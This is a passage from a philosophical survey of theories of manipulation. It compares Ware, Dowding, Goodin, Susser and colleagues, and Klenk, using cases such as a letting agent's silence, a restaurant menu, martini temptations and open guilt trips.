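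Suppose that Leila wants the canal flat for its view and would have taken it whatever the heating cost. Martin's silence changes neither her choice nor her reasons, so the first condition fails. He has tried to manipulate her but failed. If he instead says that he won't discuss running costs because he earns more on the canal flat, she understands what he is doing. If she still takes the flat, he has been unhelpful but not manipulative. Finally, if Martin doesn't know that the rent includes heating because the owner forgot to tell him, the fourth condition fails. Nobody has manipulated Leila, even though she makes the same mistake and loses the same money.

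The second condition is harder to remove on its own. Suppose Martin tells her everything about both flats but has bread baking in the canal flat when she visits. The smell puts her in a good mood, which she mistakes for liking the flat. If structuring means controlling what she knows about her alternatives, Martin has not structured them, and his trick is covert influence without manipulation. That is odd, because the bread seems about as manipulative as the silence. If structuring includes anything that makes a choice more likely, the second condition is met.

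The exceptions to the fourth condition cause further trouble. Suppose Martin handed Leila a draft agreement for the hill flat that mentions the heating, and she did not read it. She was arguably negligent, so on Ware's account Martin is not responsible and has not manipulated her, even if he kept quiet because she looked like someone who doesn't read agreements. Con artists often look for careless victims, and it would be strange if choosing such victims meant that they weren't manipulating them.

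The exception for a costless alternative depends on what counts as a cost. It excuses a great many manipulators if ordinary expenses and lost bonuses do not count, and hardly anyone if they do. The hill flat was available all along and would have left Leila better off, but she would have had to pay rent there too, and Martin would have lost his bonus. Whether the exception excuses Martin therefore depends on whether the rent and the lost bonus count as costs.

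### Consent and education

A person may want others to influence him in ways he does not notice. For instance, a patient who is trying to give up sleeping pills might ask her pharmacist to replace some of them with dummies without telling her which. Ware accepts that people may approve of the results of manipulation, think the results justify it, and even want to be manipulated. But he denies that this approval extends to the process. In his view, people always judge a process negatively when it prevents someone from acting as "a self-determining agent".

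This seems too strict for the patient, who arranged the influence herself. A better reply on Ware's behalf is that the patient understands well enough how the pharmacist is affecting her, so the third condition does not hold. Her consent then matters because it shows that she understands the influence, and it need not count as a separate excuse. Political consent raises the opposite problem, because the manipulator may be trying to obtain it. If voters agree to a policy only because the government has hidden what the policy will do, their agreement gives it little support. Noggle therefore sees manipulation as a threat to the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends.

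Education is a natural counterexample to Ware's definition. A teacher changes her pupils' tastes and values, chooses what they read, and is responsible for the results, and her pupils often have little idea of her methods. Ware said his notion of education was similar to that of the philosopher R. S. Peters, who held that educating people requires them to know that they are learning and to take part willingly. This explains why an adult who enrols on a wine course is not being manipulated, since he knows that the tutor intends to change his taste and roughly how.

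Ware's account deals less easily with a six-year-old whose teacher has seated her next to a keen reader. Ware acknowledged that a referee had found problems in what he originally wrote about children. One could say that a small child is not yet a self-determining agent, or that some manipulation of children is justified. Burnell and Reeve suggest that people worry about indoctrination mostly because it puts a person "beyond the reach of persuasion". A child who learns to enjoy reading will be easier to reach with arguments later, so the seating plan is not indoctrination, but the teacher may still have manipulated the child harmlessly.

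### Who is responsible for a manipulated choice?

If A persuades B to do something, the decision remains B's own. Ware thinks manipulation can move responsibility from B to A, which he calls transference, or "spread" it between them. He points out that more moral blame for one person need not mean less for another, unlike court damages, where a total is divided among the people at fault. Suppose a housing officer hides a tenant's payment record from a committee member, who then votes to evict the tenant. If the member had no way of knowing about the record, the responsibility passes to the officer. If she ought to have asked for it, the officer may deserve more blame than a colleague who argued openly for eviction, but this does not reduce the member's blame.

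The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the exception for negligence. If the committee member was careless enough to share the blame, her carelessness may also clear the officer of all blame. Ware would do better to let B's negligence increase B's share of the blame without removing A's.

Responsibility also explains why Ware insists on the third condition. Parents who give in to a cunning child sometimes say that the child manipulated them. Ware replies that a parent who understood what the child was doing cannot use this claim to reduce his own responsibility, and that "blackmailed" would be more accurate.

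Burnell and Reeve agree that the third condition is central but argue that the four conditions do not separate manipulation from persuasion. They imagine a smoker who gives up after a friend tells him about a televised lecture on the dangers of cigarettes. There are four versions of the story:

- The friend reports the lecture accurately.
- The friend misremembers the figures and exaggerates them.
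- The friend exaggerates the figures on purpose, because he is worried about the smoker.
- The friend reports the figures accurately, but the smoker mishears them.

Burnell and Reeve count only the deliberate exaggeration as manipulation. The smoker understands his friend's influence no better when the friend misremembers than when the friend lies, so the third condition cannot explain the difference. The fourth might, because it excuses people who do not knowingly structure the alternatives. Burnell and Reeve object that a persuader also intends a particular result and may knowingly make it more likely. They think Ware concludes too quickly that A is responsible for a result because A intended it.

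Whether this objection succeeds depends on what "structuring" means. If it means controlling what B knows, Ware can reply that the friend who misremembers does not know he is giving the smoker wrong figures. But the account then has a different problem, because it excludes Martin's baking bread. If "structuring" means making a choice more likely by any method, the friend knowingly does that, and the account wrongly counts his honest mistake as manipulation.

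Burnell and Reeve would replace the responsibility condition with one about good faith. A persuader must offer reasons he considers good ones for someone in B's position, and must be willing in principle to share his doubts. This gives the right result for all four smokers, although Burnell and Reeve admit that good faith is hard to specify and observe. It also avoids a problem with Ware's definition, which requires us to decide whether A is responsible before we can say whether he manipulated B. Often we would want to know what A did to B before deciding how far A is responsible. Ware based his analysis of responsibility partly on unpublished work by Reeve.

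### May a government override manipulated wants?

Ware used "liberal" to mean someone who thinks democratic governments should promote citizens' interests, which are related to their wants but not identical with them. The two can differ through ignorance. For example, a resident who wants a clean river may oppose a new sewage works because he does not know it would clean the river. But a government that may act on people's interests instead of their wants has a convenient excuse for ignoring what they ask for. Liberals need some limit on this, and Ware thought the concept of manipulation could provide one.

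Morriss (1982), in *Manipulating Manipulation*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. When governments and courts determine a person's interests, they may override his wants only if someone has manipulated those wants.
2. Manipulation occurs only if some specified person is both morally and causally responsible for the change in his wants.
3. Therefore, governments and courts may override his wants only if some specified person is morally and causally responsible for them.

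The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion is very restrictive, because it would forbid a government from overriding wants that grew out of an accident, a common misunderstanding, or propaganda with no identifiable author.

Ware defended himself in *Manipulation, Liberalism and Paternalism* (1982), where he discusses someone who wants to drink sulphuric acid. He says that a liberal would also require intervention if the desire had resulted from force used against the person. This is sensible, but it means that manipulation is not the only ground for overriding someone's wants, so the first premise needs at least an amendment. In his second response, *Abandoning Manipulation* (1982), Morriss claimed that Ware had conceded much of the case without noticing.

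In Morriss's own version, a man is about to drink what he takes to be alcoholic punch, but a bystander believes that it contains sulphuric acid. They agree that the man wants punch and does not want acid. Morriss argues that if the bystander stops him, the only ground is that the bystander claims to know better. It would not matter whether someone had tricked the man or he had picked up the wrong glass.

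Ware could reply that the bystander does not override the man's wants. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* that one may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, because he does not want to fall into the river. But this reply also applies to a man whom someone has tricked into drinking the acid. He does not want acid either, so the rescuer can justify stopping him without mentioning manipulation.

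Morriss seems to be right about wants that rest on false beliefs. Ware's argument is stronger for tastes and values, because knowing more of the facts may not settle what someone should enjoy. But suppose two sisters gamble more than is good for them. A company secretly cultivated the habit in one, and the other acquired it by living above a betting shop. On Ware's argument, a government may override the first sister's want to gamble but not the second's, even though the habit is the same and harms them equally. It's hard to see why their interests should differ.

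However, only the first sister has a complaint against someone. The concept of manipulation may therefore be more useful for deciding what to do about the manipulator. Ware's article refers to research on "corrective" advertising, a policy under which American regulators could make a company correct the impression its earlier advertisements had left. This kind of remedy needs a specified person or company who is responsible, as Ware's fourth condition requires, but the regulator does not have to override anyone's wants.

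### Dowding's restatement and a comparison with Goodin

The political scientist Keith Dowding gave a similar but shorter definition in his entry *Manipulation* (2011) for the *Encyclopedia of Power*. As Noggle quotes it, A manipulates B when, by restricting B's alternatives, A gets B to choose something he would not otherwise have chosen, and B does not understand that A is affecting the choice. The restriction may be physical, but Dowding says it often works through B's lack of information about the other alternatives. Martin's silence about the heating would therefore count as a restriction, so Dowding does not need a separate idea of structuring.

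Dowding's definition is easier to use than Ware's, but it leaves out the change in reasons and the manipulator's responsibility, which are both useful. The voter whom the storm would have kept at home makes the same choice he would have made anyway, so the caller has not manipulated him. Without a responsibility condition, the definition, taken literally, seems to include the shop assistant who misplaced the coffee, since he restricts what customers can find and they do not understand why they bought something else. Dowding has since taken a different approach. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) call prominent accounts in political science under-inclusive and propose conditions about the reasons an influencer gives and the influencer's honesty.

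The following comparison uses the but-for reading of Goodin's "putative will".

| | Goodin | Ware | Dowding (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes unseen | The truth, or some part of it | How A affects B's choices | That A is affecting B's choice |
| What has to change | B's choice | B's choice, tastes, values, reasons or commitment | B's choice |
| How A changes it | Deception | Restricting or structuring alternatives | Restricting alternatives, including through ignorance |
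| A's responsibility | No separate condition | Required, with exceptions | No separate condition |
| A lie to a voter whom a storm would have kept at home | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| A lie that only a negligent person would believe | Manipulation, if it changes B's choice | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if it restricts B's alternatives |

Ware's definition clearly works better than Goodin's when B misunderstands the influence without believing anything false about the world. Goodin has to stretch "deceptive" to cover the students who lured B. F. Skinner towards the door, whereas Ware can say that Skinner did not understand how they were affecting him. But Ware's definition also requires that the students structured Skinner's alternatives. Because they withheld attention rather than information, they did so only in the wide sense of "structuring", which also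 makes the forgetful friend a manipulator.

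## What does it mean for an influence to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They keep Ware's requirement that the target is unaware of the influence or does not understand it, but drop his requirement that the influencer restrict or structure the target's alternatives. Their definition therefore covers Skinner's students, whatever "structuring" means. They defend the definition with an argument about what makes a decision someone's own.

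### The argument from authorship

One can influence a decision by changing the options or by changing how the other person understands them. The manager of the car dealership changed her staff's options with overtime pay and their understanding with an argument. Susser and colleagues call both of these persuasion, because each time she appealed openly to her staff's ability to think the matter over. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

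1. When someone persuades a target, the target consciously decides what to do.
2. When someone coerces a target, only one acceptable option remains, but the target still understands the situation and consciously decides to comply.
3. Manipulation differs from both because it takes away the target's authorship of the decision.
4. If a target is aware of an influence, he can take it into account like anything else, and he remains the author of what he decides.
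5. So an influence can take away authorship only if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.
6. Therefore, manipulation is always hidden.

Susser and colleagues argue that coercion leaves the decision with the person threatened, even if he has a gun to his head. They point to Germans who refused, under threat of death, to give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis, which they take to show that refusal was possible. Someone who gives in to a threat can also explain afterwards what happened ("my hands were tied"), whereas a victim of manipulation may give an explanation that leaves out the manipulator.

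Susser and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is "part author" of his life. This authorship cannot require freedom from influence, since nobody has that. They think a decision is his own because he treats his own reasons for it as authoritative, and he cannot do this properly if part of what shapes the decision is hidden from him.

Critics could reject the third step or the fourth. Anyone who thinks nagging is manipulation will deny that manipulation must take away authorship, or will say that enough pressure can take it away too. The fourth step assumes that people who know about an influence can make allowance for it. This assumption is partly empirical, and there are experiments on it.

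Even if every step of the argument is true, it shows only that manipulation has to be hidden. The definition also implies the converse, that every intentionally hidden influence on a decision is manipulation. Suppose a bookshop owner releases a faint smell of oranges that keeps customers inside a minute longer. They don't notice it, and the owner hopes they won't, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the visit is no longer their own. Susser and colleagues could reply that the owner does manipulate them, but only very slightly.

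Klenk rejects the theory, but he thinks it has the important advantage of avoiding what he calls the demarcation dilemma. Suppose manipulation could be open. If the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If he goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Hidden influence avoids both results because the target acts willingly but doesn't know what is moving him. This advantage is real, but the dilemma may be less strict than it looks. A parent who buys his child an ice cream to get some peace is not exactly willing, but nobody has forced him.

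### Two evenings with martinis

Susser and colleagues test their view on a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. One evening her friends, who don't want to feel like lushes, parade the finest martinis in front of her to tempt her into having one. Another evening, different friends carry out the plot with the articles about calories. She reads them, suspects nothing and decides not to drink.

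According to Susser and colleagues, only the friends with the articles manipulate her. The tempters bring her to a worse decision, but she knows what they are doing and can treat the temptation as she would a martini that happened to be on the next table. Even if she struggles and gives in, the struggle is her own. Susser and colleagues use these cases against Noggle's early theory, which defines manipulation by departures from ideals. The cases are meant to show that one can openly tempt someone into choosing badly without manipulating her, and can manipulate someone into choosing well by secretly planting articles. On their argument, the remaining difference is whether the influence is hidden.

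The two evenings differ in both secrecy and the direction of the influence, so it helps to consider the other two combinations, which both support the theory. If her friends had openly begged her not to drink, they would have been trying to persuade her. If they had secretly paid the barman to keep carrying martinis past her table, they would probably have been manipulating her.

Susser and colleagues' verdict on the friends who tempt her openly is less secure. They argue that if she cannot resist, her friends have coerced her, and if she could have resisted, she has simply acted on bad reasons. But friends who offer an irresistible martini leave her more than one acceptable option, since water is also acceptable and she knows it would be better for her. Like Cohen's eccentric with the million dollars, the friends make an offer, not a threat. It therefore seems possible for influence to be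 open, very hard to resist and still not coercive. Susser and colleagues deny this, and they give the same answer about open guilt trips.

The articles that the woman's friends secretly posted raise a different problem. She knows that she read them and that they changed her mind. If her friends had posted them by coincidence, she would have had the same thoughts and made the same decision, but nobody would have manipulated her. She was moved by the calories, which she knew about, so it is not enough to say that she was unaware of what moved her. Susser and colleagues say that if she discovered the plot, she would realise that she had acted on someone else's reasons. But she was already worried about her weight, so the reason seems to be hers as well.

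It would be more accurate to say that she judged the articles without knowing that her friends had picked them to change her mind, and may have passed over others that would not have helped. This was relevant to how far she should trust the articles, and had she known it, she might have looked for a second opinion. This version of the argument depends on her friends' concealed purpose and doesn't need the idea that her reasons belonged to someone else.

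### Awareness instead of rationality

The evening with the articles also shows why Susser and colleagues make awareness their test. The woman reasons soundly from accurate information. Wood, by contrast, describes manipulation as getting around or subverting people's rational decision-making. Susser and colleagues think a person can be influenced irrationally without being manipulated, as she is by the open tempters, and can be manipulated while deciding rationally, as she is by the friends with the articles.

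The same reasoning applies to many lies. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a manipulator who wants his partner to clean the house falsely says that his partner's mother is coming to visit. Cleaning is then rational, but the manipulation works through the partner's belief about the visit, which the partner doesn't know is false. Susser and colleagues therefore treat deception as one kind of manipulation, which exploits the fact that people never have perfect information.

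Goodin regarded manipulation as a form of deception, whereas Susser and colleagues regard deception as one form of manipulation. They think there are other forms because people have weaknesses besides their susceptibility to deception. Suppose a couple are arguing, and one of them knows that the other still feels guilty about something unrelated from the week before. He can mention it in passing to wear down her resolve, without telling her anything false. Advertisers can place a product in a film so that viewers connect it with the life they would like to lead. Others take advantage of "anchoring", the tendency of an irrelevant figure to pull people's estimates towards it.

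The dealership manager's bluff about firing people fits the theory less neatly than Susser and colleagues' other examples of deception. Her staff know that she is trying to influence them, what she wants, and how threats work. The only thing they don't know is that this threat is empty. Susser and colleagues say that she has misled her staff about how she is influencing them, so "how" must include whether what she tells them is true. This extension is reasonable, since the theory would otherwise exclude many ordinary lies, but it shows that "hidden" can refer to quite different things.

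### What exactly is hidden?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that hiddenness can define manipulation, because it is hard to specify what an influencer would have to reveal. When a government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, similarly asks what must be hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the influence.

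Suppose a restaurant owner wants a customer, Dana, to order the fish. He could try any of the following:

- He prints the fish at the spot on the menu where people look first. Dana has no idea that the layout affects her.
- His cousin sits at the next table and praises the fish loudly. Dana knows that the praise is tempting her, but takes the cousin for an ordinary customer.
- His waiter brings Dana a free glass of wine and says he hopes she will try the fish. She doesn't realise that small gifts make people feel obliged.
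- His waiter warmly recommends the fish. Dana assumes that it is especially good, but the kitchen has to sell it tonight.

| | That there is an influence | Who is behind it | How it works | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu layout | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Cousin's praise | Known | Hidden | Partly hidden | Hidden |
| Free wine | Known | Known | Hidden | Known |
| Recommendation | Known | Known | Known | Partly hidden |

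If only unnoticed influence counts as manipulation, the owner manipulates Dana only with the menu. If it is enough that she doesn't know who is behind the influence, he also manipulates her with his cousin. Counting every influence whose mechanism she doesn't understand would add the wine, and counting every undisclosed motive would add the recommendation. A theory that broad would cover a large part of ordinary commerce.

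Susser and colleagues answer Sunstein by saying that a rough understanding is enough. People make reliable assumptions about why things are as they are, and a hidden influence, in the relevant sense, defeats those assumptions. Smokers can easily guess why graphic cigarette warnings exist. But suppose the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead. The warnings would look the same and disgust people in the same way, and only their source and purpose would be hidden, but Susser and colleagues say that the public would rightly feel manipulated if it found out.

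By this standard, the owner manipulates Dana with his cousin, because diners assume that the people at the next table don't work for the restaurant. He probably doesn't manipulate her with the wine, since most people can guess roughly what a free drink is for. The menu resembles a cafeteria display that puts healthier food at eye level, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* calls plausibly manipulative. Whether the waiter's recommendation is manipulative depends on what people assume about waiters. If everyone came to expect waiters to push whatever the kitchen needed to sell, the same recommendation would no longer be a hidden influence.

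A bluff at poker is acceptable partly because players expect it, so there is some reason to let hiddenness depend on common expectations. But a manipulator may choose a target who lacks those expectations. Dana, for example, may be visiting from a country where waiters recommend only what they like. We can then learn little about whether this waiter has manipulated her from what the average person would guess.

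The two papers by Susser and colleagues also define "hidden" differently. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a hidden influence is one that the target isn't aware of *and* couldn't easily become aware of. The longer paper requires that the target be unaware of the influence *or* that the influencer undermine her ability to become aware of it. Suppose Dana would have seen through the menu if she had thought about it for ten seconds. The layout's influence is then hidden under the looser wording but not under the stricter one. The looser wording fits the argument from authorship better, because a person who doesn't notice an influence can't take it into account, however easily she might have noticed it. The stricter wording has the advantage of excluding many trivial cases.

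How an influence works matters most in Susser and colleagues' discussion of Uber. They consider it manipulative to show drivers maps that mix current and predicted demand, because drivers cannot tell which is which. Lining up the next ride before the current one ends is not clearly manipulative, because drivers can see what is happening. Susser and colleagues also do not object on these grounds to messages urging drivers to keep working until they reach a round sum, but they would object if the company secretly timed the messages to bills that a driver had to pay. The driver would know who sent the message and what it was for, but not why it arrived at that moment.

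Other writers have adopted the theory with different emphases. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) says that a manipulator can hide an influence by concealing the stimulus itself, or by leaving it visible and concealing his own role or intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Covertness does seem to come in degrees, since Dana might half suspect the cousin. The paper suggests measuring it by asking people what they are aware of, or by using their ignorance of how the system operates as a rough indicator. The second measure could mislead, because few people understand how a film recommendation system works, but most know it is there to keep them watching.

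An influence should probably not count as hidden just because people don't know how it came about. Klenk (2024) notes that if people had to know this, any undeclared output of generative AI would be manipulative. So would a birthday speech written by an undeclared ghostwriter.

### Hidden intentions

If the martini case is manipulative mainly because the purpose is concealed, perhaps manipulation should be defined by covert intent alone. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad defended this view in 2019, writing in a passage quoted by Noggle that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". On his view, the influence itself may be open. Whitfield's definition likewise requires methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions.

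The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that concealed intentions might matter because someone who knows that another person is trying to influence her, but is wrong about that person's aims, may not ask whether she should resist. Othello listens to Iago because he thinks Iago is his friend. A salesman who exaggerates the merits of a product will do better if the customer thinks he is giving impartial advice.

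Covert intent and covert influence usually go together, but either can occur without the other. The man who praises his colleague because he needs a favour conceals only his aim, as she hears every compliment and knows that compliments please her. Martin's baking bread is a hidden influence with an open aim, since Leila knows that a letting agent wants her to take the flat but doesn't realise that the smell is affecting her judgement. A covert-intent theorist would therefore have to say either that Martin hasn't manipulated her or that his intention to use the smell is itself hidden.

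That second answer is tempting but risky, because most plans include both an intention about the result and an intention about the means. If concealing the means is enough, then every intentionally hidden method involves a hidden intention, and the theory hardly differs from that of Susser and colleagues. If only the intended result matters, the theory remains distinct but no longer covers the case of Martin's bread or much advertising.

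Bělohrad's wording is also narrower than Whitfield's. A person who *projects* a false intention gives others something to believe about her aims. Someone who posts an anonymous rumour obscures her intention but may not project any.

Noggle objects that many manipulators make their intentions obvious. A child who nags for ice cream plainly intends to get it. The people behind the Daisy and Willie Horton advertisements obviously wanted viewers to vote against Goldwater and Dukakis. Noggle makes a similar point about gerrymandering. He adds that people have a reason to hide almost any intention that others would object to, including the intention to steal a car. So although manipulators often hide their aims, this doesn't show that hiding them is what makes someone a manipulator.

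Whitfield has a partial answer in the case of the Horton advertisement. Its makers obviously wanted to win votes, but if they meant to do so by arousing racial fears, they could deny it. This answer depends on how they intended to win votes, so it faces the difficulty just described. It also doesn't help with the Daisy advertisement, where the appeal to fear was unmistakable.

According to Noggle, Whitfield sometimes retreats to the weaker requirement that manipulators have "plausible deniability" about their intentions. Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible it must be. The first question matters because an intention can be deniable to others without being hidden from the target. Suppose a head teacher tells a teacher, in front of colleagues, that it would be a pity if parents thought she wasn't committed to the school play. She knows that he is pressuring her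 to give up her weekends, but he could deny it to the governors, and they might believe him. A theory that counts this as manipulation no longer defines manipulation by what the target fails to see.

This may be an improvement, since the head teacher does seem manipulative. But the nagging child cannot plausibly deny anything. Noggle also thinks deniability is the wrong test, because whether the Daisy advertisement was manipulative should not depend on whether its makers could have claimed to want something else.

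### What happens when the target finds out?

Klenk objects to the hidden-influence theory because people fail to notice many influences that nobody is hiding. In his example, a patient is unaware of what a nurse does while assisting in his operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating him. Klenk's later paper adds that many decisions arise from mental shortcuts that people don't notice and that seem quite legitimate.

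Susser and colleagues can exclude the nurse because they require the influencer to intend the influence to be hidden. They argue that people expect to be unaware of some causes of their decisions, but don't expect others to interfere secretly. This reply works for the nurse and the mental shortcuts, but it doesn't exclude friends who lure someone to a surprise party, because they keep their plan secret deliberately. On a neutral definition, though, there is little harm in calling the friends manipulative and adding that nobody minds.

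Klenk's main objection is that whether something is manipulation should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how alert the target is, and certainly not on whether the target sees through the trick by luck. In one of his examples, a car salesman tries to sell a customer a more expensive model by appealing to his pride, telling him to imagine what his colleagues would think if they saw him in it. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, the salesman hasn't manipulated a customer who notices the trick, even though he has done exactly what he would have done with a less observant one.

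This objection is too strong as it stands, because many verbs describe an action partly by its result. A man who puts arsenic in someone's tea has not poisoned her if she happens to pour it away. Susser and colleagues make the same point by contrasting lying with deceiving. We can tell whether someone lied by examining only what he did, but to tell whether he deceived anyone, we must also know what the listener came to believe. They regard "manipulate" as a success word like "deceive". On this view, the observant customer shows only that the salesman tried to manipulate him and failed.

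The objection does show that the theory needs a separate word for what the salesman did. Klenk considers two ways to provide one. A supporter could say that *attempted* hidden influence is enough for manipulation, or distinguish manipulative behaviour from having fallen for it. Klenk replies that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject the first option. He sympathises with the second but thinks it comes too late, because the theory was supposed to be about manipulative behaviour all along.

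Susser and colleagues do allow for failed attempts. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation", and they require success only for the claim that someone has actually been manipulated. The longer paper uses "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, and recommends investigating whether the influencer was trying to conceal his efforts. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* similarly distinguishes manipulation, which has to succeed, from a manipulative practice, which need not. The theory therefore allows us to say that the salesman acted manipulatively towards both customers but manipulated only one of them.

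This brings the account of manipulative conduct closer to what *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls an influencer-centred account. Werner's main example is Noggle's theory, which defines a manipulative act by how the influencer intends to affect the other person's attitudes. Bělohrad's view is similar in this respect, since he counts a failed attempt as manipulation, just as a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it.

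Requiring only that the salesman try to hide his method solves the problem of the observant customer, but not of every customer who notices the trick. Suppose a customer recognises the appeal to his pride but buys the expensive car anyway because he keeps picturing his colleagues' faces. The salesman acted manipulatively, since he tried to hide his method, but he failed to hide it and the influence still worked. Susser and colleagues would have to say that he sold the car but failed to manipulate the buyer, who was moved by a bad reason. Many people would say that he manipulated a customer who knew what was happening. The requirement also doesn't cover a salesman who never tries to hide anything.

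Klenk also finds it plausible that if people can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they ought to do so, which would mean that victims are sometimes partly at fault. He counts this against the theory, but the theory doesn't imply that victims are at fault. Someone who forgets to lock the back door could have prevented a burglary, but they have done nothing wrong, and the burglar is no less guilty. Ware's exception for negligence does have a similar consequence, because it can clear the manipulator, but Susser and colleagues make no such exception.

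Klenk's practical objection is more persuasive. If manipulation disappears when people notice it, governments can try to reduce it by making either influencers more open or the public more alert. Klenk expects them to prefer educating the public, because it is politically easier than regulating companies. Victims would then have to protect themselves. Strictly, this is a prediction about politics and not an objection to the definition, and a law against attempted concealment would place the duty on the influencer. But the definition does give influencers an easy defence. The restaurant owner could print a line at the bottom of his menu saying that its design may affect what people order. If no one reads it, he has arguably become more open without changing anything for Dana.

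### Hidden influence and deception

Klenk argues that hidden influence cannot be separated from deception in the broad sense, which requires no false belief. Anyone who hides an influence leads the target astray about his aims or methods, so if manipulation is always hidden, it is always deceptive in this sense.

This is consistent with the claim that deception is only one kind of manipulation, because "deception" has two senses here. On the hidden-influence theory, deception in the narrow sense of planting false beliefs is one way to manipulate people, while all manipulation is deception in the broader sense of leading people astray.

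Dana has no opinion about the layout of the menu, so perhaps the owner has not led her astray but only kept her in the dark, which Mahon, as cited by Cohen, does not count as deception. But Susser and colleagues cannot easily make this reply. They say that hidden influences defeat assumptions on which people rely, and someone who deliberately defeats such an assumption does seem to lead people astray. Klenk also mentions a "transparency norm" proposed by the philosopher Moti Gorin, under which people should not hide intentions that bear on the interests of those they are dealing with. If this norm applies to the owner, his silence is closer to deception than to mere reticence.

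The connection gives critics another way to attack the theory, since any case of manipulation without deception in the broad sense would refute it. Klenk offers a wartime example from Krstić and Saville. American soldiers would fight only if it was common knowledge that none of their comrades would defect, meaning that everyone knew it, knew that everyone else knew it, and so on. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American defectors. They realised that the African American soldiers would recognise this as a trick, but hoped that white soldiers would not be sure of that. Even soldiers who were not racist suspected that some of their comrades were, so trust broke down and the army withdrew the African American units. Klenk concludes that the propagandists manipulated the Americans without deceiving them or hiding what they were doing.

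This ingenious example may be the wrong kind of manipulation to refute Susser and colleagues. The propagandists succeeded by making it unsafe for each soldier to rely on the others, even if he saw through the trick himself. In that respect they resemble Smith, who told the admitting officer his plan and then left her no good way to refuse. Susser and colleagues could say that both cases involve changing people's situation without subverting their decisions. But that reply relies on the distinction between manipulating people and manipulating situations, which they also hold is of limited use.

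## Are nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation even though they are open?

Wartime propaganda is an unusual test of the idea that manipulation must be hidden. Open pressure, which is non-coercive pressure that the target can see, is far more common. Here are four examples:

- A child asks a parent for an ice cream. The parent says no, because dinner is in an hour. The child asks again every few minutes, and after half an hour the parent buys one.
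- Some teenagers want a friend to smoke with them. They hold out a cigarette, tease him when he declines, and let him see that he will be less welcome if he keeps declining. He smokes it.
- Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip.
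- Two colleagues are competing for one promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival wants her to relapse so that she will lose. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of why. After a very stressful event she has a drink and then more, her work suffers, and he gets the job.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses nagging and peer pressure to smoke as objections to the covert-influence view. The philosophers Anne Barnhill and Moti Gorin published the other two cases in 2014, and Klenk quotes them for the same purpose.

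By Goodin's test, none of the four cases is manipulation. Each target does something they would not otherwise have done, so on the but-for reading the influence is contrary to their putative will. But nobody deceives them: the child really will keep asking, the teenagers really will be colder to their friend, the father really is afraid, and the rival admits what he is doing.

Ware's third condition excludes these cases because the targets can see how the influencers are affecting them. Most of his other conditions hold. The targets' choices change, and the influencers structure the targets' alternatives, at least if structuring includes making one option more tempting or less pleasant. The father and the rival are responsible for the results, although a small child might not yet be a moral agent and so might not meet Ware's fourth condition.

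For Susser and colleagues, the only condition that matters is that the influence is hidden, so open nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are not manipulation. Their term "manipulative practices" also covers attempts to hide influence, but the people in these cases don't try to hide anything.

### Coerced, or moved by bad reasons?

Susser and colleagues accept this result. They discuss Barnhill's guilt trips, Gorin's alcoholic and an example of Noggle's in which Satan tempts Christ as he fasts in the wilderness, and they deny that any of them is manipulation. Their argument is short:

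1. A target who knows about an influence either can resist it or cannot.
2. If she cannot resist it, the influencer has coerced her.
3. If she can resist it and doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons.
4. Either way, she is still the author of her decision.
5. Therefore, an influence that the target knows about is not manipulation.

An irresistible incentive, in Rudinow's sense, is one that a person could refuse only through "heroism, madness, or something similarly extraordinary". Refusing a child for the tenth time doesn't take heroism, and refusing a cigarette usually doesn't either. These targets can resist, so nobody has coerced them.

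The recovering alcoholic is a harder case, because on a bad enough day she may be unable to refuse a drink. But her rival leaves her an acceptable alternative, just as the woman who loved martinis could still have had water. A gunman makes the consequences of refusing unacceptable, whereas the rival makes it too difficult to refuse at all. Calling both "coercion" departs from Susser and colleagues' definition of the word.

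The third step doesn't fit the parent. An ice cream costs little and half an hour of peace is worth something, so the parent may have bought it for a good reason. James Dunstan's doctoral thesis, *Manipulation and Influence* (2023), describes a father who buys a toy after his child has asked for it day after day. The child has made buying it the better choice, because it will end the badgering.

Susser and colleagues could amend the third step to say that the target acts on reasons, good or bad. However, they count open incentives that the target can resist, such as overtime pay, as persuasion, so the child would then be persuading the parent. That is a strange description of a child who makes refusal unpleasant and offers only to stop. Dunstan imagines a still smaller threat, to pour someone's tea down the drain unless they obey. The threat would not coerce most people, but it isn't persuasion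 in any ordinary sense either, and he is inclined to call it manipulation if it works. Nor does it fit Susser and colleagues' view of persuasion as the paradigm of respectful influence, because the threat is open but not respectful.

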